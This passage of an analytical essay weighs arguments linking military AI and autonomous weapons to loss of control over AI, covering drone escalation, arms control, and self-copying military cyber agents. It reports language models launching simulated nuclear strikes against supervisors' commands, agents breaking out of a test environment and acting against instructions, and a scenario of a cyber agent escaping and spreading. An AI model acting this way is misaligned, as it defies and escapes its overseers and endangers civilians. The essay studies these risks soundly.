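Air defence fits this description. Bode traces its automation to the 1960s, when navies feared that low-flying missiles would reach a ship before its crew could react. The French Crotale system detects and tracks targets by itself, and its operator has limited time to override its choice of sensor. About 89 states now operate some kind of air defence system.

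The assumptions are weaker when no missile is incoming. In Iran, planners had prepared many of the targets months in advance, so an officer could have spent another hour on each with little military disadvantage. Bogosian also points out that militaries automate slowly. In the 70 years after the Second World War, tank crews shrank from six people to four, and destroyer crews from about 350 to 250. Bogosian wrote before militaries used drones on the scale seen in Ukraine, but the figures are still a good reason not to assume that militaries automate everything they can.

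Speed matters most when autonomous weapons fight one another. According to Aguirre, their designers face a dilemma because commanders want to know in advance what their own weapons will do, but an enemy can exploit predictable ones. Designers therefore have a reason to make weapons react in ways nobody can foresee and faster than anyone can follow.

### How two automated forces could start a war

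Suppose two rival countries, A and B, patrol a disputed strait with armed drones. Each drone is allowed to fire at anything that seems to be attacking it. Each country's command software is allowed to send reinforcements and, if it loses ten drones within a minute, to bomb the base the enemy drones came from. Both governments accepted these rules because they feared losing a whole fleet before an officer could respond.

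1. A faulty navigation signal sends one of A's drones across the boundary, straight towards one of B's.
2. Two seconds later, B's drone classifies the approach as an attack and shoots A's drone down.
3. A's other drones detect the shot and fire back. Apart from the navigation fault, every machine has followed its rules.
4. Within 20 seconds both countries' software sends reinforcements, and each program treats the other side's reinforcements as preparation for a larger attack.
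5. After 50 seconds A has lost ten drones, so its software bombs B's base. The people at the base are the first to die.
6. After three minutes, duty officers read their first reports. B's officers learn that A crossed the boundary and bombed a base. A's officers learn that B fired first. Both reports are true.
7. The two governments have to decide whether this was an accident while their software recommends further strikes. If the bombs also destroyed a radar that B uses to detect nuclear missiles, B's leaders may fear that a nuclear attack comes next.

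Such an exchange dies out or grows depending on how many replies each attack provokes. If the average is 0.8, one accidental shot leads to about five attacks in all before the fighting stops, but if it is 1.2, the fighting grows. With five seconds between rounds, the fighting would reach its 24th round after two minutes, and that round would contain about 80 attacks. If an officer had to approve each reply and took a minute to do it, there would be only two rounds in that time, and the second would contain fewer than two attacks.

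Requiring an officer to approve each counterattack can therefore help even if the officer never refuses, because it slows the exchange and may give someone more senior time to telephone the other side. Approving every name on Lavender's list, by contrast, does nothing to reduce its errors. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had a few minutes to consider a computer's warning of American missiles, and he correctly judged it a false alarm. Nobody in the strait has a similar chance to intervene until the base is already burning.

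Bogosian expects less danger, because a government can pay compensation for a lost machine but can't replace a dead soldier, so a clash between drones should be easier to settle. That is a good point about the first 50 seconds, but it doesn't apply once bombs have hit the base. A reader of the essay compared the risk to the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms drove share prices down by about 10 percent within minutes before they recovered. Bogosian replied that software able to run a military campaign could also distinguish a border scare from a real war. It might, if it had data on the navigation fault. But A's software was right that B was shooting at its drones, and more intelligence alone would not have revealed why.

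*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises two sets of simulations that tested whether AI escalates conflicts. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models act as the leaders of rival nations, choosing among actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five tended to escalate at first, sometimes suddenly. They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most of them occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models and found that some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands, and that better reasoning did not eliminate this behaviour.

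These results are a reason not to give a language model command of anything dangerous. They are weaker evidence about real armies, because the models were playing a game and the ones Fujimoto and Benz name are now well behind the best available. The simulations also do not measure how two fleets of drones would interact. Defence ministries could test that directly by running rival fleets' software against each other and counting the shots fired in response to an accidental one.

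#### What kind of control would people lose?

In the strait, people lose control because nobody can stop the drones in time, but they lose it only for minutes, and the drones are still following their orders. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes losing control of a system that has AI as one component from losing control of advanced AI in general. The drones are an example of the first kind. They will run out of fuel and ammunition, and none of them will try to stop its operator from switching it off afterwards.

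This could become a very large disaster if it led to a wider war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) breaks the chance that smaller wars lead to a war between great powers into four factors: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join them on opposite sides, how often that creates pressure to escalate, and how often diplomacy fails to relieve the pressure. If great powers join opposite sides in one smaller war in ten, half of those wars create pressure to escalate, and diplomacy succeeds 98 percent of the time, then one smaller war in 1,000 becomes a great-power war. If faster weapons reduced diplomacy's success rate to 96 percent, the risk would double.

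Those numbers are only an illustration. Kempkey and colleagues do not estimate the size of the risk, but they think more small wars would probably raise it. No Cold War proxy war became a direct war between the superpowers, which they attribute partly to leaders having hours to decide and ways to talk to each other. In 2024, 61 conflicts involving at least one state were active, the most in data going back to 1946.

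Kempkey and colleagues also describe how smaller wars might lead people to lose control of AI itself. A government under attack may deploy a system before testing it properly. If the war has killed or displaced its officials, it may let AI do their work and give it access to money, intelligence and communications. In the confusion, people may not notice that the system has begun to pursue other aims. This scenario is closer to what those who warn of catastrophic risk fear than anything in the strait is. Kempkey and colleagues call it the most speculative part of their paper, and it depends on weaker states acquiring very capable AI.

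### How practice becomes a norm

The argument from habit relies on the work of Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark. Scholars usually study international norms by following what governments say in treaties and debates. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) objected that this neglects what armies do. Bode's later project, AutoNorms, examined how China, Japan, Russia and the United States design and use weapons with autonomous functions. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, notes that they often do so out of public view.

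Bode finds that a low standard of human control can take hold without anyone proposing it. Engineers give a weapon more autonomous functions, armies train crews to supervise it, and the crews' reduced role comes to seem normal. Diplomats then promise to preserve human control without asking how much control the crews still have. In her lecture *Which practices shape norms*, Bode said that public debate has in this way validated the lower standard without scrutinising it. *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026) quotes her as saying that an operator sometimes has as little as ten seconds to approve an attack.

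The evidence for this is good, at least for air defence, where the practice is decades old and several disasters led to published investigations. But the continuum argument also requires that people carry the low standard over from war into other areas, and then apply it to AI powerful enough to escape their control. Bode worries about the first step, a "slippery slope" from military practice to policing, welfare and employment. She does not extend the slope to superintelligence, so it is up to catastrophic-risk advocates to show that it continues that far.

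That will be difficult, because civilian developers did not need the army's example to let AI agents write and run code with little supervision. They did it to save time, and some of those agents acted against instructions in 2026. The habit may even spread from civilian developers to armies, which now buy language models from companies whose engineers are used to working this way. A researcher could test Bode's slippery slope by looking for police forces, benefit offices or AI companies that cite military practice to justify weak oversight.

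Norms that grow out of practice can also be reversed. Armies laid antipersonnel mines for most of the twentieth century, and then most of the world's governments gave them up. Five of those governments have since reversed that decision. Even so, the history of landmines gives some support to campaigners who want explicit rules now, before officers spend whole careers approving targets in ten seconds.

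### Would a misaligned AI need an army?

An AI misaligned with its developers' aims might kill people with weapons that armies had already built. *Dark Speculation* (2025) lists unauthorised control of advanced weapons, including nuclear arsenals, among its four examples of possible AI catastrophes. This argument works only if armies own many weapons that software can command, the AI can take them over, and they give it power it could not easily get elsewhere.

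Lavender does not threaten a loss of control, because it has no aims of its own. A better version would assign more accurate scores but would still have no aims. The same is true of the software that keeps a drone pointed at a tank. Neither program will become a superintelligence, however many people it helps to kill, so loss of control has to come from a different system that can plan and act, such as an agent built on a language model.

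It is also unclear whether a superintelligence would need autonomous weapons. Bogosian argues that it could manipulate people, hack computers, build its own robots or use biotechnology, so a ban on AI weapons would hardly slow it down. Turchin answers that an AI only somewhat more capable than people, and in a hurry, might use whatever weapons already exist. If both are right, autonomous weapons make a difference only if an AI is capable enough to seize them but still needs them. Nobody knows whether AI would stay at that level for years or for a week.

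#### Turchin's four conditions

Drones could also cause a global catastrophe without any misaligned AI. A person could order the killing, or a hacker could. Turchin notes that the program for it need not be intelligent, since it has only to find a human, kill the human and repeat. He identifies four conditions under which swarms would become a danger to the whole world:

1. AI as generally capable as a person arrives late, while narrower AI and manufacturing advance quickly.
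2. Drones become extremely cheap, at less than a dollar each.
3. Defences against drones lag behind.
4. International tensions lead armies to build swarms as a strategic weapon that can kill civilians.

In 2018 the cheapest suitable drone cost about $30. Turchin used a round figure of ten billion for the world's population, so killing everyone with one drone each would have cost $300 billion, even if every drone had found its victim and no one had defended themselves. Such drones could fly only a kilometre or two, so the attacker would also have needed a way to deliver them to every inhabited place on Earth. Turchin concluded that swarms alone were unlikely to cause extinction and put the chance at about 1 percent. He thought they were much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons.

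The condition about timing counts against the continuum argument. Turchin's swarms are most dangerous if superintelligence is slow to arrive, so they are more an alternative to a superintelligence catastrophe than an early stage of one. Anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years has less reason to worry about them.

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, set a lower bar, counting any event that kills at least a million people across several regions as a global catastrophe. They still thought autonomous weapons were unlikely to meet that bar on their own in the near future. One reason was limited supply, as a 2019 forecast expected the world's armies to buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade.

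The war in Ukraine has made that forecast out of date. Judging by figures Breaking Defense reported in 2025, Ukraine alone had bought about two million drones. If half the drones in such a fleet killed one person each, they would reach the threshold of a million deaths. But few of those drones had AI guidance, and an attacker would still have to get the fleet to several regions of the world. Maas and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for now, but limited drone production is no longer the reason.

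They were more worried about AI in or around nuclear weapons, which can kill millions of people without a swarm. This is probably the best case for the argument from force, because a misaligned AI with access to launch systems would not need to build anything. Governments seem to understand the danger. Public statements by nuclear-armed states indicate that they all prefer to keep AI out of launch decisions, according to *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025).

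### Cyber weapons that could copy themselves

Dubber and Lazar, of the Australian National University, think both sides of the debate have focused on the wrong kind of machine. In their view, people who study the ethics of military AI concentrate on physical weapons and on whether machines should make lethal decisions, and neglect loss of control, while AI safety researchers discuss loss of control only vaguely. Dubber and Lazar complain that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues' 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks lists many kinds of human misuse but offers little more than conjecture about how a deceptive superintelligence would escape control.

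Dubber and Lazar's own candidate for loss of control is the military cyber agent, an AI that plans and carries out attacks on computer networks without human help. They compare a rogue drone to an industrial accident because it soon needs fuel, ammunition and repairs, whereas a rogue cyber agent would need only computers. If it copied itself across networks in many countries, defenders would have to find every copy, because any they missed could start spreading again.

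The argument has four main steps:

1. AI tools can already do most of the separate tasks in a cyberattack, although in 2025 they could not yet reliably direct a whole operation.
2. States have reasons to combine these tools into a single agent. Such an agent could threaten an enemy's electricity, fuel and water, or retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed the government. This would especially attract countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons.
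3. Competition would push states to deploy the agent before they had tested it fully.
4. An agent that could copy itself might escape, either during an operation or from the laboratory, and would be extremely hard to remove.

A program built to disable power stations could go on disabling them after losing contact with its makers. The agent would not need to be superintelligent, or to develop a hatred of humanity or even a new aim. WannaCry and NotPetya, much simpler programs that could not adapt, spread around the world in 2017 and caused losses of more than $14 billion.

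The escape is the weakest step in Dubber and Lazar's argument. A capable model is large, and running it in pieces on scattered computers would be slow. They accept this but regard it as an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve within a few years. They answer the objection that defenders would notice the traffic by citing thieves who copied hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without being detected promptly. Since they wrote, OpenAI's agents have broken out of a test environment, which makes an escape from a laboratory more plausible. But no known system has spread and survived in the way they describe, and they found no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous cyber agent.

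Their definition of a catastrophe also includes events far short of extinction, such as those on the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. A long failure of power and water could kill that many people, starting with hospital patients and others who cannot leave, so it should concern humanitarian campaigners as much as anyone. Yet the draft rules on autonomous weapons deal with machines that apply physical force, and Aguirre's essay sets cyberweapons aside as a separate issue.

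Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban would work. Cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a state cannot show an inspector the software flaws it plans to exploit without making them useless. They recommend keeping such agents away from proxy forces, limiting the release of dangerous models, and building better defences. They also want power and water companies to keep manual controls and offline backups. These measures would help a hospital whether the attacker was a rogue agent, an enemy army or a criminal.

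### A treaty as a rehearsal

Aguirre's main argument is about diplomacy. Autonomous weapons and very powerful AI both tempt governments to race, involve military secrecy, and become harder to predict as they improve. Controlling either would require some trust between rival powers. Aguirre argued that governments would not develop this trust suddenly, and that autonomous weapons were a good place to start because the public disliked them and few companies made money from them. He called them the "easiest possible opportunity" for military powers to cooperate successfully.

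A reader replied that a treaty on autonomous weapons looked easy only because the weapons were not yet useful, and that this would change as they became effective in battle. The reader was right. By November 2026 armies were using AI-guided drones in large numbers, weapons companies had invested heavily in autonomy, and the conference in Geneva could not agree to negotiate a treaty. If the talks were a rehearsal for later agreements on AI, they went badly, and governments may even have learned that they can block such talks with few consequences.

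Aguirre may still be right that governments need practice, but the failure raises doubts about how much of the experience would carry over to an agreement on superintelligence. Such an agreement could begin with the few countries able to build the technology, so Geneva's consensus rule need not apply. The incentives also differ. An army that gives up autonomous weapons may lose a battle to one that keeps them, whereas no country would benefit if an AI escaped everyone's control, so governments that believed in that danger might find an agreement easier to accept.

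Verifying limits on drones might also differ from verifying limits on the most advanced AI models. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of inspectors under the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, who measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for the AI in a drone. Training the most advanced models takes large data centres, which are easier to find than code. Practice in inspecting drones might therefore teach governments little about inspecting data centres. Even skills in inspecting nuclear weapons are fading, as New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

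Bogosian argues that armies should build AI weapons because these would face higher standards of safety and ethics than any other AI, and civilian developers could learn from the results. He disclosed that he was then starting work on a research proposal for the US Army. The hasty checks on Lavender's lists and the secrecy around how armies use such software count against this prediction of high standards.

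### Are present victims only a warning?

A humanitarian campaigner could accept every step in these arguments and still dislike them. If the people killed in Zaporizhzhia matter because their deaths are evidence of what stronger AI might do, then showing that this evidence was misleading would remove the reason to care about them.

Aguirre's essay gives this objection some support. He calls it a "deep moral error" to let machines decide to take a human life, so he plainly cares about the issue for its own sake. But he also writes that such moral concerns are "not foremost" in terms of expected utility, and his calculations reflect this. He estimates that a 10 percent rise in the probability of nuclear war would cause an expected 500,000 to 150 million deaths. A reader pointed to a possible benefit, calculating that automation would save about 650,000 lives over three decades if it prevented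 a quarter of the 87,000 deaths in state conflicts each year.

Suppose a nuclear war would kill four billion people and has a 10 percent chance of happening in those three decades. Its expected toll is then 400 million. If autonomous weapons raised the chance of war to about 10.02 percent, a change too small to detect, the added expected deaths would cancel out the 650,000 lives saved. The weapons' effects on the people they target are almost irrelevant to this calculation.

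The continuum argument also affects which victims get attention. Aguirre sets aside AI that helps people identify targets because his subject is weapons that act by themselves, so he leaves out everyone Lavender marked. Kempkey and colleagues set aside the direct harm of smaller wars because scholars have already measured it well. Both choices are reasonable in work about catastrophe, but a movement that took its priorities from them would have little to say to most of the families in Gaza.

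The harms of battlefield autonomy and loss of control over AI share causes, so some of the same measures reduce both. Kempkey and colleagues recommend concentrating on factors that contribute to several dangers at once, including the shrinking time for decisions and the erosion of norms. Campaigners have complained about both of these factors for years. People can treat today's harms as a warning about loss of control and still help those being harmed.

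How far the answer goes depends on the measure:

| Measure | For people whom armies attack now | Against later loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum time between a recommendation and a strike | Gives officers a chance to check the target | Slows exchanges between automated forces |
| A reliable way to cancel an attack | Lets a pilot spare an ambulance | Lets people stop a system that misbehaves |
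| Records of what the software did | Help families and courts find out what happened | Help investigators find agents that exceed their orders |
| Assistance to victims | Pays for care, rehabilitation and lost income | No effect |
| Protection of AI models against theft and escape | Little effect | Makes it harder for dangerous copies to spread |

Some other proposals fit both the humanitarian and existential-risk approaches. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want armies to keep a substantial human presence on the battlefield, publish detailed reports on what their autonomous weapons do, and let independent monitors into the command centres that direct them. Their main concern, which Heyns shared, is that such weapons make war easier to start.

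But shared causes cannot justify the whole of either programme. Paying for artificial limbs does not help prevent a loss of control over AI, and securing a data centre does not help someone who has lost a leg. An organisation that cared about present victims only where the two programmes overlap would leave out the assistance that humanitarian disarmament was partly founded to provide.

### Agents matter more than drones

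The argument from speed is the strongest of the four. Its assumptions are easy to understand, armies already remove people from air defence decisions when time is short, and it holds even if every machine obeys its orders. On its own, though, it shows only that autonomous weapons could start or widen a war. To show that they lead towards loss of control over AI, an advocate has to add that the same competition will push armies to give capable agents broad powers before anyone has tested them properly. That claim is plausible, and the risk is probably greater in computer networks than on a battlefield, because software there can copy itself and does not depend on a supply of ammunition.

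This version does not depend on a classifier becoming a superintelligence. It also implies that catastrophic-risk advocates should worry less about quadcopters in Ukraine and more about language models that armies connect to their command systems or cyber weapons.

Military records would support the argument that battlefield autonomy leads towards loss of control if they showed that commanders dropped an approval step after a rival became faster, or shortened safety tests because of a war. Exercises with current models would support it if agents exceeded their orders more often under time pressure from commanders, or if people could not shut them down once they had access to several networks. The argument would look much weaker if armies at war kept their slower checks and their agents stopped reliably when told to. A defence ministry could run most of these tests, and a government that wanted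 outsiders to trust its military AI could publish the results.
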